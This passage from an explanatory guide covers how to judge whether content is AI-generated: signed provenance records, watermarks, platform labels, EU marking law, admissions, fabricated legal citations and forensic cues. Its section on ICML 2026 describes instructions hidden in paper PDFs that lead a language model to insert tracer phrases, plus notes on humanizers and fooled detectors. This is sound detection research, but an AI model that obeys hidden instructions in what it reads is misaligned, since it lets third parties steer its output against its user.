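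An AI image generator follows the same steps with different assertions. Under the guidance in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), it records an action called "created", the time, the name of the software and a code for the type of source, which is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for pure model output. The generator can also record the model's name and the prompt, but the standard requires neither.

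A checking program then does the following.

1. It verifies the signature with the signer's public key. If somebody has altered the claim since the signing, this check fails.
2. It examines the signer's certificate, a credential from a certificate authority, and looks for that authority on a list of trusted ones that C2PA maintains.
3. It checks that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. An independent time-stamping service can supply proof of the date.
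4. It recomputes the hashes of the picture and the assertions and compares them with those in the manifest.

If everything matches, a tool with a trusted key made these statements about this exact file, and neither the file nor the statements have changed since. The match doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA notes in its explainer. For example, a signed photograph of a staged scene passes every check. The record also doesn't normally identify a person, because the key belongs to the software or device. In terms of Schnell's chain of claims, a valid record from an AI generator establishes that a machine process made the item, but not who ran it.

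### Small edits and misused keys

A genuine photograph can acquire an AI record through a minor edit. Under C2PA's scheme, the editing program shows this by starting its manifest with the action "opened" instead of "created", linking to the original file and describing the change. A separate code for the source, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", covers existing material that a model has corrected or augmented. The program can also record which part of the picture changed. One example in the white paper marks a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle where AI removed a tree.

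A reader of such a manifest could easily tell a photograph with a blurred corner, like Khanna's, from a synthetic scene. But recording the region is optional, and the white paper uses the codes inconsistently. Its example of an existing file that AI has enhanced uses "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which its table defines as material that a model created entirely. A platform that searched only for that code would label the enhanced photograph as AI-generated. It is safer to check first whether the manifest begins with "created" or "opened".

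If the original file had no record of its own, even an "opened" entry shows only that the program edited some earlier file, not whether that file came from a camera or from another generator. Edits can also go unrecorded. If somebody crops a picture in software that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in software that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

Signed records are also reliable only if nobody misuses the signing key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Adam Horshack, a contributor to a Nikon news site, soon showed that the camera could produce fraudulently signed images. Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a customer email published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates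 after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. heise's *Photo news* found that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

Time-stamps could not separate the genuine photographs from the forgeries. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a time-stamp normally keeps an old record usable by proving that it was signed while the certificate was valid. But the camera's certificate was also valid when it signed the forgeries. C2PA allows an issuer to revoke only the signatures from a certain period, but Nikon's flaw apparently dated from the launch of the feature, so genuine photographs lost their certificates along with the forgeries. Anyone who relies on a signed record should note which program checked it and on what date, and repeat the check if the case is still open months later.

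### The plain metadata field

The source codes in C2PA manifests come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. A generator can also write one of these codes into an image's ordinary metadata, without a manifest or signature. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in the metadata of an image from Meta AI that had no Content Credentials. Files from two other generators, Kling AI and HappyHorse, had an AI label in a different unsigned field.

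You can read the field with a free metadata viewer, and some platforms read it automatically. According to Pinterest's help pages, quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the platform analyses an image's metadata under the IPTC standard and runs classifiers for images with no obvious marker.

A positive reading shows that some person or program wrote an AI code into the file, but the code is unsigned, so it does not show who wrote it or whether it belongs to this picture. An editing program may add it after a small retouch, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could add it deliberately. Cameras do not normally write the code, so a positive is still good evidence when nobody stands to gain from faking it. In a dispute, it is worth finding an earlier copy of the file from another source before relying on the field.

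### Watermarks in the content

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text, so it can survive when a file loses its metadata. SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, covers all three. For images, one neural network adds a pattern too faint to see, and another reads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, lists the image version as surviving common edits more than 99% of the time, and the text version as only moderately robust and needing long passages.

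Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains text watermarking. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses a variant of the method. A language model writes one word at a time and usually has several acceptable candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" to describe a cold day. Normally a random number determines which one it picks. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words, but the choices look just as random to a reader. Someone with the key can work out which choices it would have produced and test whether the text matches them more often than expected by chance.

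An older and simpler scheme makes the arithmetic easier to follow. At every position, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model leans towards green words. In a text without the watermark, about half of the tokens are green by luck. With $n$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

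A text of 200 tokens, 140 of them green, has a $z$ of 5.7. Unwatermarked text would produce a count that high about once in a hundred million passages. A text of 20 tokens, 14 of them green, has the same green share, but unwatermarked text would reach that share about once in 17 passages. A watermark test on a sentence or two is therefore close to useless. Factual passages and computer code also carry a weaker watermark because they allow fewer choices of wording.

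This kind of calculation gives watermarks an advantage over ordinary detectors. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes watermark detection as "largely calibrated by construction", because the company that inserts the mark also tests for it and can calculate how often unmarked text will trigger the test. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that rate. *AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have published papers and code for their schemes, but that it is unclear how closely these match the versions in use. Google could not explain why SynthID gave two different results for the Levy Armstrong picture, which suggests that the calculation does not account for some failures.

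A positive result for Claude's watermark means that Claude was probably involved in the text at some point. Anthropic says that the test cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Claude also chooses every word of a translation, so an essay that a student wrote alone in Spanish and had Claude translate into English would carry the watermark throughout.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or format their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on their work. Anthropic says proofreading changes too few words for the text watermark to register reliably. That seems right for the text, but Claude also attaches a Content Credential to supported files when it produces or processes them. A person who had Claude convert a finished poster to another format could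 get a file with a signed AI record but no AI-written content.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in images from OpenAI and Runway, so a positive result no longer establishes that a Google tool made the picture. Other companies use separate keys, so a negative result from one company's test is no evidence about another's models. Tests can also be hard to access. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported finding detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and it fooled all but one of those detectors. Anthropic offers a public checker for files but, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, restricts its text test to approved organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and educational bodies.

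### What a record, or its absence, does to the odds

Suppose that 40% of AI items still carry a readable record when somebody checks them, that one genuine item in a thousand carries one, and that an item is equally likely to be AI or genuine before the check. Among 1,000 AI items and 1,000 genuine ones, 400 AI items and one genuine item have a record, so the probability that an item with a record is AI is 400/401, or 99.8%. The other 600 AI items and 999 genuine ones have no record, so the probability that an item without one is AI is 600/1,599, or 37.5%.

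When an item has a 50% chance of being AI-generated, finding a record raises that to near certainty, while finding none lowers it only to 37.5%. If $r_A$ is the share of AI items that carry a record and $r_G$ is the share of genuine items that do, finding a record multiplies the odds that an item is AI by $r_A/r_G$, which is 400 here. Finding none multiplies the odds by $(1-r_A)/(1-r_G)$, which is 0.6 here.

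The results depend heavily on how many genuine items carry a record. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that an item is AI-generated after each finding, with $r_A$ fixed at 40%.

| Genuine items with a record | Starting at 50%: record found | Starting at 50%: none found | Starting at 5%: record found | Starting at 5%: none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 37.5 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
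| 1% | 97.6 | 37.7 | 67.8 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 88.9 | 38.7 | 29.6 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is plausible for photographs. If the label is "AI-generated", every camera picture with a marked AI edit counts as a genuine item with a record, and such edits may become very common as phones and photo editors add AI tools. Someone who checked mostly genuine pictures and treated every record as proof of AI generation would then be wrong about seven times in ten. The error largely disappears if the label is "AI was involved", or if the checker reads the record closely enough to distinguish "created" from "opened".

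About 95% of AI items would have to carry a record for its absence to lower a 50% suspicion below 5%. The 40% in the example is an average over people with different motives. Someone who intends to deceive is more likely to choose a tool that adds no marks, or to post a copy that has lost them. If only 5% of deceptive items carry a record, finding none lowers the probability that an item is AI-generated from 50% to 48.7%. Most disputed items probably belong to this group.

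C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge an item by the presence of credentials alone. The one exception is a file that supposedly came straight from a device that signs everything it records, since a missing or broken record contradicts that claim.

### Seventeen files on four platforms

Most people see a post rather than the original file, possibly with a label that the platform added after reading the file's marks. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how much information is lost at this stage. They asked ten widely used AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street, and got nine images and eight videos because not every tool offered both. They examined each file with a metadata viewer, a C2PA checker, OpenAI's verification tool and Google's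 SynthID test. Fifteen of the 17 files contained at least one machine-readable mark. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

They posted the files from an empty account to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which accepted only the videos, and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

Leaving out the Luma files, which had no machine-readable marks, raises the labelling rate only slightly, to 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so missing marks explain little of the failure. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, yet it labelled none of the OpenAI and Runway files, all of which had valid C2PA records. X missed every file from Adobe and CapCut, which also had valid records. Gemini was the only tool whose files were all labelled on every platform. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the Luma files, so they must use something besides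 machine-readable marks. YouTube has an internal detection system and lets creators remove its labels, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Before treating a platform's label as a provenance record, a coder should find out what triggered it.

The team then downloaded the posts. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools still detected their own. This fits the fact that metadata is stored alongside the content, while a watermark is part of it. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI labels into the downloaded files, including as C2PA records. A signed record in a TikTok file may therefore reflect the platform's decision about a post and contain nothing from the original generator. The signer's name shows whether the record came from TikTok or the generator.

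Seventeen files from one prompt and one account are too small a sample to estimate any platform's rate precisely. The 61% is probably higher than the rate for AI content in general, because the team uploaded files straight from the generators, with their marks intact. In the same study, a third of the deepfakes that coders identified by hand in posts on sensitive topics had a platform label.

Indicator had run a similar test in March 2026 on more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. These are the labelling rates from the two tests.

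| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |

The change in Instagram's results is too large to be explained by the small sample. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. It did poorly in March partly because Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to files from its own generator. The September image from Meta AI still had no Content Credentials, but it had the plain metadata field, and Instagram labelled it.

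According to the IPTC, YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in the March test but missed the only OpenAI video in the September test. That video came from OpenAI's developer site, which may have made a difference, since Indicator had found that even the device used for an upload affected the result. Platforms have improved overall since October 2025, when Indicator's earlier audit found correct labels on only 169 of 516 posts. But the rates change too quickly to reuse last spring's figure as $r_A$, so a monitor that needs the number should upload its own test files during the period it is studying.

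Wrong labels on human-made work are harder to count because nobody has tested for them at this scale. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work is labeled AI-generated.

### The marking duties in the EU AI Act

Marks became more common in 2026 partly because European law began to require them. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever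 is higher.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who use the systems to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many of those who post deepfakes on social media.

The law does not require a particular mark, but a voluntary code of practice sets out practical ways to comply. The European Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Anthropic, one of about 190 signatories, now watermarks text from its current models and several older ones, wherever in the world people use them. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the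 threshold for "very short" at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussions with major providers (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

These duties should raise the share of new AI items that start out with a mark. The date of an item now matters when it has no detectable mark. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that content in circulation before 2 August 2026 does not need marking retroactively, so a missing mark on an older picture has no legal significance. On a newer picture, a missing mark is weak evidence that the picture is not AI-generated, since some providers may not comply and the marking duty does not stop platforms from stripping the metadata. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms keep AI labels attached when users reshare a post, but of the four platforms in the September test, only TikTok consistently wrote its labels into downloaded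 files.

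## Admissions, disclosures and traces left by the tool

Even if a file has no readable mark, its origin may be known, because people talk about how they made things and forget to delete traces left by their tools. Most evidence of this kind rarely points to AI by mistake, but all of it misses a lot of AI-generated content.

The strongest evidence is an admission against the speaker's own interest. Work that obeys a hidden instruction planted to catch automation is nearly as strong. Credits to an AI tool in a software project and chatbot phrases left in a text rank next. Disclaimers and labels are a little weaker, because people sometimes add them as a precaution. An invented citation is the weakest evidence on its own, since people were getting citations wrong long before chatbots.

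### Admissions that cost the speaker something

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats received a recorded call in a voice like President Joe Biden's. It told them to save their vote for the November election. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted orchestrating the call and testified that he had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording. The magician had told NBC News in February 2024 that Kramer hired him, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Because both had admitted their part in the transaction, a detector could have added little.

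Kramer faced decades in prison if convicted, so he had little reason to say he had commissioned the fake if he had not. His stated motive, to warn people about the dangers of AI, deserves less trust because it helped his defence.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His defence had argued that the suppression law did not cover the primary, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate there. None of these arguments concerned how the recording was made. In Schnell's chain of claims, the evidence had already established the process and the person, and the jury decided only whether Kramer had broken those particular laws. A monitor would therefore have been wrong to drop the call from its list of AI incidents after the verdict.

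Researchers collect admissions from testimony, interviews, social media posts and replies to journalists. It helps to save the exact words and note whether the speaker was in a position to know and what they stood to gain or lose. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording gains by calling it AI-generated, and a comedian may credit a chatbot with a sketch as part of the joke. Neither statement harms the speaker, so neither deserves as much weight as Kramer's.

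People can also admit AI use on someone else's behalf. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Pennsylvania, concerns a motion that contained at least eight false citations. After the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer who had led the drafting swore that a new law clerk had used AI research tools without the firm's knowledge. This account shifted blame from the lawyer to the clerk, whom the firm had dismissed. The clerk had named two tools, which gave the account some support, but the court heard this from her former employer. The lawyer also reported that at least two detectors had rated the clerk's written explanations of the citations 100% AI-generated. These scores add little because the explanations were a separate document from the motion.

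Other admissions may be partial. In an Oregon case, a lawyer whose filing cited two fabricated cases said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar and awkward sentences, but not for legal research. That may be true, or he may have admitted only as much as he thought would explain the citations. A careful coder would record AI editing as admitted and other AI use as undetermined.

Denials are much weaker evidence than admissions. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, a lawyer whose brief was full of invented material denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and the filing of a wrong draft. He later admitted that he had used generative AI and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment", according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) reports that the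 court suspended him on 16 April 2026. Many admissions are made like this, after someone in authority has asked. Most people who use AI are never asked, so their work is missing from collections of admissions.

### Instructions hidden in a PDF

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large annual research conference, had two rules for the people who reviewed papers for its 2026 meeting. One allowed language models as an aid, for example to polish a review, and the other banned them. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban, or had said that either rule was fine, worked under it. To find violations, the organisers used a trap that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe:

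1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each submitted paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added text to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They looked for each paper's two phrases in its reviews, and a person checked every match.

The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases. If a reviewer who has never used a chatbot happens to use five of the phrases, those five make ten pairs, so the chance that they include the pair drawn for that paper is about one in 1.4 billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 18,000. ICML calculated a probability of 0.0001 that it wrongly flagged even one of the reviews written under the ban.

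A detector that judges style cannot offer this guarantee. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach behind ICML's trap, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a reviewer whose natural style resembles a model's would face repeated accusations. A test based on random phrases doesn't depend on how anyone writes, and the size of the conference affects it less. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 80 false accusations in 80,000 human reviews. Rao and colleagues' statistical test produced no false flags in more than 10,000 reviews.

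A reviewer who notices the hidden instruction can still cause a false positive by quoting it in the review to complain about it, so ICML had people read the matches.

ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, because these people had to review in order to submit their own work. Some flagged reviewers then wrote to the organisers to acknowledge the violation. ICML does not report how many did so, but their admissions are a different kind of evidence that supports the flags.

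The trap catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and copy the output with the phrases intact, so the 1% does not estimate how many reviewers used AI. News of the trap had spread for almost the entire review period, so reviewers who had heard about it could remove the instruction. Models also did not always follow the instruction. In ICML's trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had done better by telling the model to open its review with an invented citation, which appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

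Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had flags on more than half of their reviews. If models follow the instructions about four times in five, a reviewer who pasted in model output for every review would usually be in that group. Many of the others probably used a model for only some of their reviews, or rewrote its output.

Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for another conference, ICLR 2024, were AI-assisted. That is compatible with ICML's figure, which counts only people who accepted a ban, broke it and took little care to hide it. According to ICML, a flag shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point, not how much of the review the model wrote.

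### Credits in code and phrases left in text

Software developers sometimes say in a code comment, the project's documentation or a commit message (the short note that accompanies each change) that they used an AI tool. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) relied on these disclosures in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* because generated code is almost impossible to tell from handwritten code. In February 2024 they collected 14,785 established projects from the hosting site GitHub and searched them for several spellings of ChatGPT and Copilot.

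The search returned 3,004 mentions after automatic filtering, but only 1,292 (43%) met the researchers' criteria when they read them, so a keyword count alone would have more than doubled the total. Many of the false matches came from software that connects to ChatGPT and so mentions it by name. Two people checked a sample of 341 mentions and disagreed on only 14, so deciding what counts is fairly easy once somebody reads the passage.

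Many of the 1,292 mentions may not mark AI-generated code. A single project supplied 1,000 of them. Its developers had used a Copilot feature that writes descriptions of proposed changes, and they reused those descriptions as commit messages. The AI wrote the messages, but the code may have been entirely human, so anyone who labelled the code from the credit could get a thousand labels wrong. The criteria also admitted documents that only set rules for AI use, and commits in which a developer deleted an earlier comment crediting AI. A credit can easily disappear from the current version of a project this way, although the project's history may preserve it.

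The mentions came from 156 projects, about 1% of the sample. The true share of projects containing AI-written material was surely higher, because the search covered only two tools and found only the uses that developers mentioned. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), which examined another 728 commits, issues and proposed changes in which developers admitted using ChatGPT, argues that developers should keep such records so that others can trace where code came from. If projects adopt this practice, less AI use will go unrecorded, though the practice will spread first among people with no reason to hide anything.

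In prose, the equivalent trace is a chatbot's remark to its user that the user forgot to delete, such as "as an AI language model" or an offer to revise the draft. Researchers can search for a list of these phrases and read each match. A match inside an article about chatbots, a quotation or a parody is not evidence of AI use. In the middle of a product review or a paper's introduction, it is very good evidence that somebody pasted in a model's output, though it does not show how much of the surrounding text the model wrote. The method catches only people who did not reread their text, and it will find less as newer models produce fewer such phrases.

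### Required statements and voluntary labels

A rule can require people to say whether they used AI, but how much the answer reveals depends on the rule's wording. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rules, reports that since December 2024 the federal district court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief. The lawyer certifies either that no generative AI program helped to draft the document or that, "to the extent such a program was used", a person verified the text. A cautious lawyer who used no AI could truthfully sign the second version, so treating it as an admission would misclassify some human-written briefs. A researcher who trusted the first version could be misled by people like the lawyer in the divorce appeal. One plaintiff in that court repeatedly used AI without including a certificate and received a warning.

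Disclosures to academic conferences also leave the extent of AI use unclear. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, required authors and reviewers for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model, and said that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. A disclosure under that rule may cover a few corrected sentences or an entire draft, so it is good evidence that AI was involved but poor evidence that AI wrote the paper.

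Labels that creators add to their own posts raise similar problems, as do disclaimers on political ads. Anyone collecting these labels has to separate those that creators chose from those that the platform added automatically, which many sites display in much the same way. Creators may label a lightly retouched photograph to avoid a penalty, or an obvious joke for effect. If the platform's wording covers "altered" as well as AI-generated material, an honest label may describe ordinary editing. The more serious weakness is that people who post deepfakes to deceive have every reason not to label them.

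### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, with plausible names and page numbers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps the best-known collection of court decisions on such fabrications, which he finds through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The collection had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

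Charlotin bases *AI Hallucination Cases* on what judges write and does not try to establish independently where a citation came from. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call.

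The AI tool column in Charlotin's table also shows how strong the evidence is. "Implied" means that "the court suspects that AI has been used" but nobody admitted it, Charlotin told Burton in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. "Unidentified" generally means that the party admitted using AI without naming the tool. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the table on 12 October 2026 and counted the 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. The tool was "Implied" in 321 of them (55%), "Unidentified" in 145 (25%) and named in 117 (20%). A researcher who kept only cases with an admission or a named tool would exclude more than half of the entries.

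Some "Implied" entries rest on weak evidence. In a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the judges wrote that a man representing himself may have had some help, "including, perhaps", from a program such as ChatGPT. In a Georgia bankruptcy case, the court could not find one cited decision and noted that it might be an AI hallucination, though a mistyped reference could produce the same result.

The kind of error helps to separate these possibilities. In the Nebraska divorce appeal, the court listed 20 problem authorities in the brief. Six had an incorrect citation, which a tired person can produce, although most of those entries had other faults too. Four were cases that did not exist. One of these had the name of a real decision, and the brief cited it five times, with quotations that the court could not find in Nebraska law. The lawyer's explanation was copying from a legal database, but that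 does not produce a nonexistent case with untraceable quotations. A British tribunal put the question to Microsoft's Copilot. When the tool returned fabricated Court of Appeal citations, the judge concluded that the party's representative had relied on AI research. The test showed that a common tool makes such mistakes, though it would have been stronger evidence if Copilot had returned the same fake citation.

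Courts often don't need to decide whether AI was used. The Nebraska judges held that their analysis was the same either way, because lawyers must always check their citations. In December 2026 the same court dealt with two fictitious citations in *State v. Smith*, where the lawyer denied that anyone had used generative AI to write the passage. The judges referred her to the disciplinary authorities without deciding where the citations came from. Newsroom America reports in *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) that a tracker of AI failures run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among its 48 documented incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved, even though the entry mentioned the denial. Lee (2026) handles this better in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warning that his 100 entries mix confirmed, suspected and disputed cases and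 that inclusion does not establish AI use.

Nobody seems to have measured how many "Implied" entries are wrong. Errors are probably rare where a filing contains several nonexistent cases with quotations, because lawyers had little reason to invent those before 2023. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025, which is hard to attribute to ordinary carelessness, although judges and Charlotin were also looking harder by then. A search of briefs filed before 2022 would show how often lawyers invented citations without AI, just as old essays were used to measure a detector's false-positive rate.

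Invented citations reveal AI use only when the tool makes up a case and the user doesn't catch it. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models. The use of AI in court filings may well have grown over the same months. As models improve, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings will contain invented citations, so the count becomes a worse measure of how many filings AI helped to write.

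### Why admitted items make a misleading sample

People who disclose AI use, or get caught, differ from those who hide it successfully. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases from Charlotin's collection in which lawyers were responsible. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Lawyers at large firms may use AI less, but they also have colleagues who can remove an invented case before filing. In Vaquill's later count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. A detector trained on "AI-written briefs" from this collection would learn mostly from hurried or untrained writers.

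Unlike people who hide their AI use, those who disclose it willingly have no reason to rewrite the output or run it through a humanizer. They also tend to work where AI is acceptable.

Suppose 1,000 authors submit machine-written abstracts. Two hundred disclose it and leave the text unaltered. The other 800 hide it, and 400 of them use a humanizer. Detector A performs as Pangram did on the recent abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, catching 86.5% of unaltered text and 3.4% of humanized text. Detector B is hypothetical and catches 80% of unaltered text and 50% of humanized text.

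| Group | Abstracts | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, unaltered | 200 | 173 | 160 |
| Hidden, unaltered | 400 | 346 | 320 |
| Hidden, humanized | 400 | 14 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 533 | 680 |

On a test set made only from disclosed abstracts, A has a sensitivity of 86.5% and B has 80%, so a buyer would choose A. Among all the machine-written abstracts, A catches 53% and B catches 68%. With $d$ as the share of AI items that their makers disclose, and $Se_D$ and $Se_H$ as the sensitivity on disclosed and hidden items, the sensitivity that matters is

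$$Se = d \cdot Se_D + (1-d) \cdot Se_H$$

For A this is $0.2 \times 0.865 + 0.8 \times 0.45$, or 53%. A larger set of disclosed items would give a more precise estimate of $Se_D$, but $Se_H$ would still be unknown.

The damage is worse if the builder also treats every undisclosed abstract as human. A's 360 flags on hidden abstracts and B's 520 would then count as false positives, which penalises the better detector more. Dated controls avoid this problem for the human items. For the AI items, a builder can generate text and disguise it the way hiders do, then report those results separately from the results on admitted items. Planted instructions can add some real cases of concealment, like ICML's 795 reviews, but only from people who hid their use carelessly.

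## Forensic cues and how well people read them

Many disputed items have no provenance record, admission or leftover chatbot phrase, so the only evidence is the item itself and whatever anyone can find out about the event it shows. Forensic cues arise because a generator imitates a photograph, a voice or an essay without going through the process that normally produces one. For example, it doesn't capture light with a sensor or need to breathe while speaking, so it sometimes gets the lighting or the breathing wrong.

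### Cues in pictures

A camera views a scene from a single point, so lines that are parallel in the scene, such as the top and bottom edges of a row of windows, meet at one vanishing point when an analyst extends them across the photograph. If the sun or a single lamp lights the scene, lines drawn in the photograph from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that cast it should also meet at one point, because each line follows the path of the light.

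*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined images from OpenAI's early generator DALL-E 2. The perspective of buildings and shadows was mostly consistent within small areas but not across the whole image. Reflections were often implausible, presumably because they are less common in training images. According to the paper, larger generators might eventually get perspective fully right. It also notes that people are not very sensitive to perspective errors, so measuring perspective is better than judging it by eye.

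Inspecting images by eye can also produce false alarms. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for viewers, shows three girls whose shadows fall beneath and slightly behind them, while a nearby tree's shadow falls to its left, which is a real inconsistency. The guide also faults another picture because the shadows of the legs are not parallel. The sun casts parallel shadows on flat ground, but perspective can make them spread apart in a photograph, and a kerb or slope can bend them. Rejecting every picture with non-parallel shadows would mean rejecting many genuine ones.

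When somebody has altered part of a real photograph, the lighting may be inconsistent. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) defines several such errors precisely enough for a coder to use. In one, the shadow points in a new direction while the shading on the object stays the same. In another, a visible object is missing from a mirror or other surface that should reflect it. The paper also warns that an AI model may spot a moved shadow from the boundary around it without considering the light. In a real case, that boundary would be useful evidence of editing, but it would not show whether the editor used AI.

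Sensor noise is a cue that people can't see unaided. The pixels of a camera's sensor respond to light slightly unevenly, so every picture it takes carries the same faint pattern. An analyst with other pictures from the camera can extract the pattern and test whether the disputed picture contains it. A match is good evidence that the camera took the picture, and a patch without the pattern suggests that somebody inserted something there. A missing pattern is weaker evidence that the picture came from elsewhere, because resizing, heavy compression and the processing inside modern phones can destroy it.

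Compression also leaves traces in an image. Saving a JPEG rounds off the values in small blocks of pixels, and saving it again adds a second round of errors. If one region has a different pattern of errors from its surroundings, it may have come from another file. But platforms and messaging apps recompress nearly everything. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025), which has AI models explain their verdicts on images, lists excessive compression traces among the possible signs of AI. These traces are a poor guide for pictures that have circulated online, since genuine ones usually have them too.

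The most familiar cues are visual. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) lists merged body parts, waxy or glossy skin, cinematic drama and public figures in unlikely settings. Merged limbs are still hard to explain in a genuine photograph, but beauty filters also produce waxy skin, and good photographers can make real scenes look cinematic.

### Cues in video and sound

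Video can also be checked for consistency over time. A speaker's lips close for "m", "b" and "p", so an analyst can step through the frames to see whether the mouth closes when the sound occurs. Objects should also stay the same after something briefly hides them. A hand that passes behind a cup should come out with the same ring on it, and no extra person should appear in a crowd while a lamp post blocks the view. These errors last a fraction of a second, so they are easy to miss at normal speed.

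Lip movement has become a much weaker cue for fully generated video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) note that Google's Veo 3 produces speech with matching lip movements and background sound in one step. Checking lip movement is still more useful when someone has put a new voice over existing footage, although a poor connection or a badly dubbed broadcast can also put genuine speech out of sync with the lips.

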